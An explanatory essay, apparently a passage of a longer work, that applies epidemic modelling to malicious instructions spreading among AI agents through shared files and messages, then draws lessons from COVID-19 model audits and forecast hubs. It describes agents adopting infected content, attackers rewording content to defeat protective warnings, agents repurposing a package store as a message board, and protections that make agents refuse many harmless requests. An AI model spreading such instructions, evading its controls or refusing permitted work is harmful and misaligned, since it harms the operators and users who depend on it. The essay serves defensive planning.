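Suppose a company wipes the memories of 100 infected assistants at the same moment. Each assistant opens one shared file a day, 20 percent of the shared files are infected, and an assistant that reads an infected file adopts its content 70 percent of the time, so each assistant has a 14 percent chance of infection per day. After five days, 53 percent are infected again, even if none of them has written a new infected file. If the company also cleans 95 percent of the infected files, only about 3 percent are infected after five days.

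Wiping the agents one by one has a similar weakness. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that once an infection is widespread, operators would have to reset most of the infected agents at once, or the rest would reinfect the ones that had been reset. The modeller can compare several procedures, such as cleaning the files first, wiping the agents first, or pausing all writing while doing both.

Contact tracing could work better for AI agents than for people. Kerr and colleagues calculate that COVID-19 tracers can follow a chain of infection back about two to five steps at most, because people test positive for only 10 to 14 days and each step takes 2 to 4 days. A company can trace a failure back to the file where it began for as long as it keeps its agents' logs.

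Tracing a contact requires records from both sides. Scott and colleagues note that downloads of Australia's tracing app corresponded to 24 percent of the population. Since the app worked only if both people used it, it could trace at most 24 percent of 24 percent of contacts, or about 6 percent. Similarly, if half of all AI agents belong to companies that share logs, investigators can trace at most about a quarter of contacts in an evenly mixed population. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes BlockA2A, a system that secures communication between different kinds of agents, anchors its audit logs in a blockchain and makes it possible to revoke an agent's access. Like the app, it would cover few contacts if few companies adopted it.

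Protecting a small number of hubs can make it much harder for an infection to persist. In the earlier example of 9,900 agents with 5 contacts each and 100 with 200 each, an infection persisted if its spreading rate was above 0.016. If the operator makes the 100 hubs immune, the other agents keep about 3.6 usable contacts each and the threshold rises to about 0.26, sixteen times as high. Protecting 100 randomly chosen agents would raise it by only about 1 percent. For files, the operator could require a scan before a file reaches, for example, its tenth reader. Rescanning it with the same software adds little, because a scanner that misses the harmful content once will probably miss it again.

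Limits on outside connections reduce the number of seeds without changing R inside the company. Suppose ten seeds arrive each month, R is 2 and each chain has a 64 percent chance of dying out, as in the superspreading example. About 3.6 seeds a month would start a lasting outbreak. Blocking 90 percent of all seeds would lower this to 0.36, or about one outbreak every three months, but each outbreak would be as large as before. A virus has to enter a country before it can spread there, but an AI agent can invent a harmful shortcut without outside contact. Agents can also use permitted connections in unexpected ways, as when they turned a store of software packages into a message board.

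### How many agents need protection

If operators protect a share v of agents, and the protection prevents a fraction e of the infections that would otherwise occur, R falls to R × (1 − v × e). Setting this equal to 1 gives the share that they have to protect:

v = (1 − 1/R) / e

The table uses R values of 1.3 and 2.1, the lowest and highest early R from the shared-file experiments. It also uses 4.2, the highest number of new infections per cycle in *AgentWorm*, as if it were a full R. An effectiveness of 0.43 matches that of the strictest written rules in *AgentWorm*.

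| R without protection | Share to protect if e = 0.95 | Share to protect if e = 0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 24% | 54% |
| 2.1 | 55% | More than 100%, so impossible |
| 4.2 | 80% | More than 100%, so impossible |

Weak protection cannot control a very infectious failure, even if every agent is protected. With an e of 0.43, full coverage works only if R is below about 1.75.

In the formula, an effectiveness of 95 percent could mean that the protection works perfectly in 95 percent of agents and not at all in the rest, or that it lowers every agent's chance of infection by 95 percent at each exposure. Both give the same R early on, but they differ under repeated exposure. If an unprotected agent has a 50 percent chance of infection at each exposure, the second kind of protection lowers that to 2.5 percent. After 50 independent exposures, 72 percent of protected agents are infected, compared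 with about 5 percent for the first kind. This difference is important when an attacker can easily retry.

A more serious problem is that copies of the same AI model can fail together. If every agent has protection that fails independently in 5 percent of agents, R falls from 4.2 to 0.21, and an outbreak that starts with one infected agent reaches about 1.3 agents on average, including the first.

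The protection might instead work in every agent 95 percent of the time and fail in all of them at once the other 5 percent, perhaps because an attacker has found wording that defeats the warning. The average R is still 0.21, but R is 4.2 when the protection fails. An outbreak would then infect about 98 percent of 10,000 evenly mixed agents that nobody resets. Averaged over both cases, an outbreak reaches about 480 agents instead of 1.3.

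To simulate failures shared by all agents with the same version of a protection, the program should decide once per run whether each version works, instead of deciding separately for every agent. The modeller also needs enough runs to see these failures. If a shared failure has a 5 percent chance of occurring in each run, 20 runs have a 36 percent chance of containing none.

Using several AI models helps if they fail independently. If five models each run a fifth of the agents and one fails, R is 0.84 and the infection dies out. With only two models, R is 2.1 when one fails, so a large outbreak is still possible among half of the agents. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often share errors, so the simulation should also include cases where several fail together.

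### What protection costs

An agent that ignores every message can't be infected by one, but it is useless to its team. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) studied this tradeoff in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, using a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents. They gave one agent a malicious instruction and recorded how often the team caused an explosion. Separately, they tested whether protected agents still accepted unusual but harmless requests.

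The simulation included two kinds of protection: a written instruction to be wary of suspicious messages, and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of having refused an unrelated malicious request. Each had a passive version and an active one, in which the agent also tried to stop the malicious instruction from spreading.

| Protection | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
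| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The figures are averages over five OpenAI models. With one version of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion, but the model also accepted far fewer harmless requests, which a company that tested only security would not have noticed. Acceptance of these requests fell from 92 percent to 26 percent with the passive instruction and to 17 percent with the active one.

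Whether the passive instruction is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a company's agents receive 1,000 unusual but harmless requests a day and suffer one attack a year. The instruction would cause about 127,000 additional refusals a year and lower the chance that the attack succeeds by 10.5 percentage points. It would be worth using only if a successful attack did at least as much harm as 1.2 million refusals. The active memory protected slightly better on average and caused no measurable increase in refusals.

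*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes the security tax as an observed trade-off in which stronger controls make teams less effective. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) goes further and calls the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination "fundamental". The results for false memories suggest that the loss of effectiveness depends on the kind of protection and can be close to zero. But Peigné and colleagues tested older models in one laboratory, with only 12 malicious prompts. Their measure of how well a team works, its willingness to accept odd requests, is also imperfect.

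The arrangement of the team also matters. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* compares 13 arrangements for browser, desktop and coding work, and distinguishes harmful tasks that agents refuse during planning from those that fail during execution. An epidemic model should make the same distinction, because an agent stopped during execution may already have passed the instruction on. The simulation should also count completed tasks, so that the modeller can compare what each measure prevents with the work lost because of it.

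### Attackers and operators who react

Attackers may look for ways around any protection that works. One program repeatedly rewrote content to try to defeat the written warning. Although it could read the full conversations, its best version persuaded only about 5 percent of first partners. That test used one AI model, so the modeller should also let the protection weaken over time. With an R of 4.2 and every agent protected, e has to stay above 76 percent to prevent outbreaks. If it starts at 95 percent and attackers reduce it by 5 percentage points a month, outbreaks become possible again after about four months.

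Operators also react to forecasts and to the outbreak itself. Kerr and colleagues point out that an optimistic forecast can lead officials to relax restrictions, which makes the outcome worse than predicted, while a pessimistic one can have the opposite effect. Covasim lets users write countermeasures that begin when the simulated outbreak reaches a certain size. A company could use such a rule to simulate pausing file sharing once staff have found 20 infected agents.

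The run without the new countermeasure needs the rule too. Suppose an outbreak would infect 5,000 agents if nobody reacted, 400 if operators paused file sharing, and 100 if the company had also screened files from the start. Screening then prevents 300 infections. Comparing 100 with 5,000 would give 4,900, but the operators would have prevented most of those anyway. The Seattle estimate has the same weakness. If cases had kept rising without the November restrictions, people might have stayed at home or officials might have acted later, and infections might not have tripled.

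Protection can also encourage operators to take more risks. If screening lowers the transmission probability by 40 percent and operators respond by giving each agent 67 percent more contacts, R returns to its original value. A company that introduces screening should therefore keep measuring how many contacts its agents have and update the simulation when the number changes.

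## Judging how far to trust the results

A simulation of AI agents has almost no past forecasts to judge it by, but the epidemic models it is based on have many. During the COVID-19 pandemic, modellers published millions of projections, and researchers later compared many of them with what happened. These comparisons show what errors to expect even from models with much better data.

### The audit of CovidSim

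CovidSim is an individual-level model from Imperial College London. A week before Britain's first lockdown, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare restrictions. An audit published in 2021 tested how strongly the model's results depended on its inputs. CovidSim has 940 inputs, but many of them, such as most of the vaccination settings, had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the model's developers, the auditors examined 60 inputs and found that 19 of them mattered to the results.

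They gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the program 3,000 times in each of two scenarios. Both included home isolation, household quarantine, social distancing and school closure. The last two started and stopped according to the weekly number of new intensive care cases.

| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly cases that start and stop the restrictions | 60 and 15 | 400 and 300 |
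| Average uncertainty in the inputs | 20% | 20% |
| Average uncertainty in predicted deaths | 61% | 39% |
| Variation explained by the top three inputs | About half | About two thirds |
| Recorded British deaths | Far above the average prediction | Closer, but still a poor match |

The program amplified the uncertainty in its inputs, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, about threefold in one scenario and twofold in the other. For the stricter scenario, *Report 9* gave 8,700 deaths. The auditors' runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times the *Report 9* figure. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard inputs reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. Other plausible inputs led to the same total in under 200 days, so a hospital planner who saw only the single run would have expected far more time to prepare.

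The auditors used a sensitivity analysis to measure how much of the variation in the results came from each input. The three most important inputs were the delay between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolated.

A modeller of AI agents can use the same method to decide what to measure next. Suppose an infected agent has 3 to 6 contacts an hour, stays infected for 15 to 60 minutes, and infects 5 to 50 percent of its contacts. R could then be anywhere from 0.04 to 3. If the values are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the transmission probability accounts for 69 percent of the variation in the logarithm of R, the duration for 25 percent and the number of contacts for 6 percent, so counting contacts more precisely would do little to narrow the range of R.

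A sensitivity analysis covers only what somebody chose to vary. The auditors varied parameters, the numbers fed into the program, and concluded that studying these alone was not enough. Structural uncertainty is about whether the program includes the right processes and connects them correctly. Scenario uncertainty is about the conditions of the outbreak, such as which restrictions a government imposes and when. The simulated epidemics started too slowly in both scenarios, which suggests that the real epidemic began earlier than the date assumed in *Report 9*.

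Structural uncertainty is probably larger for AI agents, because researchers have had little chance to learn which processes matter in real outbreaks. For example, the projection by Zhang and colleagues that nearly every agent would stay infected depends on the assumption that cleaned agents can be reinfected immediately. If cleaning made them immune instead, nearly every agent would still be infected once at the same rates, but eventually none would remain infected. Researchers could not discover this by varying only the success rate.

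The speed of a simulated outbreak can also depend on how the simulation is designed. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the typical gap of ten time steps between one infection and the next came mainly from the users' schedule. A company could not learn from testing a fifth model whether ten steps would mean ten hours or ten days in its own offices.

### What *Report 9* was for

*Report 9* can be defended on the grounds that it compared policies and did not claim to forecast the death toll. Its best-known figure, 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, was for a scenario with no restrictions and no spontaneous change in behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called this scenario unlikely, and warned that the effect of many measures would depend on how people responded.

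The report's comparison of policies is more reliable than its predictions of deaths. Ferguson and colleagues simulated three packages of strict measures with four values of R0 and five thresholds for starting restrictions. Predicted deaths over two years ranged from 5,600 to 120,000. But in all 20 combinations of R0 and threshold, the package with all four measures had the fewest deaths, followed by the one without household quarantine and then the one without school closure, so a government could have chosen between them without knowing R0 exactly.

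But the advantage of closing schools depended on the assumption that children transmit the virus as much as adults do. All 20 combinations included this assumption, so their agreement did not test it.

Rankings can also change with the inputs. Ferguson and colleagues simulated milder measures that lasted three months, with and without school closure. When restrictions started early and R0 was 2.4, adding school closure slightly increased the reduction in peak demand for intensive care beds, from 67 to 69 percent. With an R0 of 2.2, it lowered the reduction from 69 to 48 percent, probably because stopping more infections during the three months left more people susceptible to a second wave. The ranking also depended on the goal. Even with an R0 of 2.4, the measures prevented fewer deaths when school closure was added. A company that temporarily pauses its AI agents could also face a second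 wave if infected files are still there when work resumes.

### When the assumed policies are wrong

Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions*, checked Covasim projections for 72 cities and regions. They had made the projections in the summer of 2020 to help choose sites for a vaccine trial that autumn. For most places, they had simulated unchanged restrictions and four ways of easing them, in which transmission rose by 10 or 20 percent after six or ten weeks. The projected range ran from the lowest median result to the highest.

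The number of diagnosed cases fell within the projected range in only 27 of the 72 places, and most of the other projections were too low. Where governments changed their policies roughly as assumed, 25 of 51 projections were right, compared with 2 of 21 elsewhere. Correct policy assumptions were the only statistically significant predictor of success in the final analysis. They multiplied the odds of success by about 15, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 209. The simulation's fit to earlier cases and deaths made no significant difference. A good fit to a past outbreak among AI agents is therefore weak evidence that a projection will be right.

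The New York projection counted as a success, but its range of 741 to 416,358 new infections was too wide to be much use for planning. Paris had a narrow range, with 0.41 to 0.52 percent of residents diagnosed in 30 days, but the actual figure was 3.70 percent. The ranges covered only differences between the scenarios' median results, so they left out chance variation and much of the uncertainty in the fitted values.

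Houdroge and colleagues recommend that modellers work with policymakers and update projections when policies change. This should be easier inside a company than in a country, because managers can commit to a response in advance and the modeller can simulate that response instead of guessing what it will be.

### Scoring forecasts and scenarios

Two large projects in the United States collected projections before anyone knew the outcome, so their record is harder to dispute than a model's fit to old data. The Forecast Hub collected teams' forecasts for the next few weeks, while the Scenario Modeling Hub collected projections for several months under stated conditions.

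| | Forecast Hub | Scenario Modeling Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Time ahead in the main evaluation | 1 to 4 weeks | 3 to 12 months |
| How often the combined model's 95% interval held the true number | 90% | 78 to 80% |
| The same for single models | 31 to 93% | 40 to 42% at the median |
| Combined model's error compared with a simple baseline | 39% lower | 39 to 58% lower |

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 Forecast Hub models over 79 weeks. The models predicted weekly deaths in the 50 US states, the country as a whole and four other areas. One model was a baseline that used the latest week's number of deaths as its central forecast. Nine of the other 27 models did no better than the baseline.

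A modeller can always make an interval contain the true number by making it wide enough, so counting how often this happens is not enough. Cramer and colleagues therefore used a score that penalises both width and misses. For one 95 percent interval, the score is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the true number falls outside it, and lower is better. If 150 agents become infected, an interval of 100 to 200 scores 100 and an interval of 50 to 500 scores 450. If 210 become infected, the narrow interval scores 500 and the wide one still scores 450.

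The combined forecast ranked first less often than any individual model's, but it ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time, and no individual model was as consistent. Using additional data, such as people's movements, did not guarantee accuracy. Errors were about 76 percent larger four weeks ahead than one week ahead. The models were least reliable when hospitals most needed a warning, because they tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising. They also tended to predict too many while deaths were falling.

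*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) examined 14 published rounds of longer-term projections. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two uncertain conditions that could each take two values. For example, a new variant might spread slowly or quickly, and few or many people might accept a vaccine. Four to nine teams simulated all four scenarios.

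A projection can miss because its scenario never happened or because the model is wrong. To separate the two, Howerton and colleagues scored only the weeks and scenarios closest to reality, which were 31 percent of the total. Choosing these with hindsight favours the projections, but they still had 41 to 104 percent more error than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use newer data. The projections also correctly showed an increase in only 24 percent of the periods when cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the scenarios closest to reality did not produce the best scores, so some projections were probably right for the wrong reasons.

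The method of combining the teams' results also mattered. Suppose one model predicts 10 to 20 infected agents and another predicts 1,000 to 2,000. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives 505 to 1,010, which neither model supports. The hub instead averaged the models' probabilities, which in this example would give each range half the weight and show that the models disagree. It also left out the most extreme values. Combining simulations of AI agents may help less, at least at first, because most would use transmission rates from the same few experiments and share any errors in them.

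New variants invalidated the assumptions of seven rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The teams took about five weeks to publish results after finalizing the scenarios, and Omicron made one round obsolete before they could publish it. AI companies release new models every few weeks, and a change of model can make measured transmission rates useless. If a company switches models every eight weeks and a simulation takes five weeks to prepare, the simulation's results are current for only three weeks.

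Later rounds of the Scenario Modeling Hub suggest a partial solution. They always allowed for a new variant that evades immunity, and no unexpected variant overturned their assumptions. The last round grouped variants broadly by how well they evaded immunity instead of trying to predict individual ones. A modeller of AI agents could likewise simulate a next model that is half, just or twice as susceptible as the current one, without knowing which model it will be.

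The harder problem is the lack of a track record. By May 2022 the Forecast Hub had over 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. For AI agents there are only a few partly documented events. A model whose 95 percent intervals contain the true number only 79 percent of the time still has a 49 percent chance of capturing it in all of three independent outbreaks, so three successes would be weak evidence that its interval for a fourth is reliable.

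Companies could start a record of dated forecasts for small, frequent events, such as how many agents will read a flagged file next week. They would not need to build the system from scratch, because *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for combining and evaluating forecasts from many teams.

### Warnings that people act on

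A forecast can look wrong because people act on it and prevent what it predicts. Britain changed its strategy on the day *Report 9* appeared and adopted almost all its recommended measures within days. Critics later called the model too pessimistic because deaths stayed far below its figure for an epidemic without restrictions. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a doctor who warns a patient of a likely heart attack within ten years. The warning was not a mistake if the patient then stops smoking and stays well.

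Publishing several scenarios partly solves the problem. Suppose a company's simulation gives 4,000 infected agents by Friday if nobody acts and 100 if staff pause file sharing. Staff pause it, and 120 agents become infected. The right comparison is with the 100, and the simulation came fairly close. This result does not confirm the figure of 4,000, just as the fall in Seattle's cases could not confirm what would have happened without restrictions.

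This works only if one of the scenarios resembles what people did. Van Basshuysen and colleagues point out that many people reduced their contacts before any order took effect, and that two people can obey the same rule very differently. Under a German rule that allowed a household to meet one other person, someone could see the same friend every time or a different friend every night. Similarly, staff who are forbidden to share files might wait or might paste the text into emails, which would let the infection keep spreading. The modeller should therefore record what staff did as well as which rule was in force.

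The same philosophers suggest giving models some credit for prompting useful changes in behaviour, but they reject building a model to frighten people into acting. A company that always chose the most alarming inputs could similarly lose its staff's trust.

Uncertainty about behaviour also affects claims about the past. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* stated, without giving a range, that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. One difficulty is accounting for the voluntary restrictions already in place that week. In the letter *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepted on the Inquiry's behalf that it had not sufficiently expressed the uncertainty. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the Inquiry had found that ministers failed to grasp the difference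 between forecasts and scenarios.

### Which uses are defensible

The models' rankings of countermeasures have the best support. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023), 16 teams used 17 models to compare four ways of reopening workplaces in an American county of 100,000 people. The combined models gave a median of 48,100 infections if all workplaces reopened immediately and 8,527 if they stayed closed for six months. The individual models' figures varied widely, and a single model typically captured less than half of the combined uncertainty. But the models generally ranked the options in the same order, and all of them ranked immediate reopening worst for infections. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes similar agreement between models in studies of Ebola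 and foot-and-mouth disease.

The order reversed when the teams counted days of closure, so the decision-maker still has to choose the goal. The teams also had to agree on how to count. In the first round, some counted days of closure from different dates, and the disagreement disappeared once they discussed it. Teams that simulate AI agents could easily make a similar mistake by defining "infected" differently.

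A ranking of interventions depends on which processes the model includes. If simulated agents exchange messages but not files, cleaning files will always look useless. The modeller should check whether the ranking stays the same when the model's structure changes, as well as when its parameter values change. If the ranking changes with the structure, the result is still useful because it identifies the disagreement between model versions that an experiment needs to settle.

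Simulations can also help researchers decide what to measure and log. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* argues that, when a pathogen is entirely new, researchers must learn how it spreads before they can identify useful control measures. Failures that spread among AI agents are closer to that case than to a familiar disease, which is a reason to log who reads and writes what before refining estimates of how well each countermeasure works. But the input that causes the most variation in the results isn't always the most valuable one to measure. If screening files is the best option whether the transmission probability is 5 or 50 percent, a more precise figure won't change the decision.

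Modellers cannot currently defend an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose a modeller multiplies three guesses: 10 seeds a year, a 1 percent chance that each starts a large outbreak, and a 0.1 percent chance that a large outbreak becomes a catastrophe. The result is about one in 10,000 a year. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one in ten million to one in ten. Running the simulation a million times would not narrow that range, and there is no series of past catastrophes to check the estimate against.

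The modeller can still work out which conditions would make a large outbreak possible, such as when a protection fails in every agent at once and the response also takes more than an hour. A company can prepare for those conditions without knowing how likely they are.

### A checklist for readers

In *Wrong but Useful*, Holmdahl and Buckee (2020) suggest asking about a COVID-19 model's purpose, assumptions, uncertainty, data and setting. They note that modellers seldom show structural uncertainty, so a narrow range can give false confidence. The following checklist adapts their questions to AI agents and adds several more.

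| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the failure spread at all? | The only evidence is a rising number of cases. |
| Is this a forecast or a scenario? | The headline number appears without the actions it assumes. |
| What counts as infected? | The modeller uses the rate of harmful acts as the transmission probability. |
| Which inputs did someone measure? | The result depends mainly on assumed contact or cleaning rates. |
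| Who can reach whom? | All agents mix evenly, or the model leaves out shared files. |
| Where does the range of results come from? | The modeller repeated one set of inputs with different random numbers. |
| Would other rules change the answer? | The modeller varied the numbers but never the structure, such as whether cleaned agents become immune. |
| Can a protection fail everywhere at once? | The program decides separately for each agent whether it works. |
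| Which records did the modeller fit? | There is one best fit to reported cases, although other values would fit equally well. |
| Has it predicted anything new? | The modeller compared it only with the outbreak used to fit it, or never with a simple baseline. |
| When does it expire? | The rates come from AI models that the company no longer uses. |
| Can someone else run it? | The code is unavailable, or another computer gives different results. The CovidSim auditors could reproduce *Report 9* exactly in one cloud service but not on a Linux machine. |
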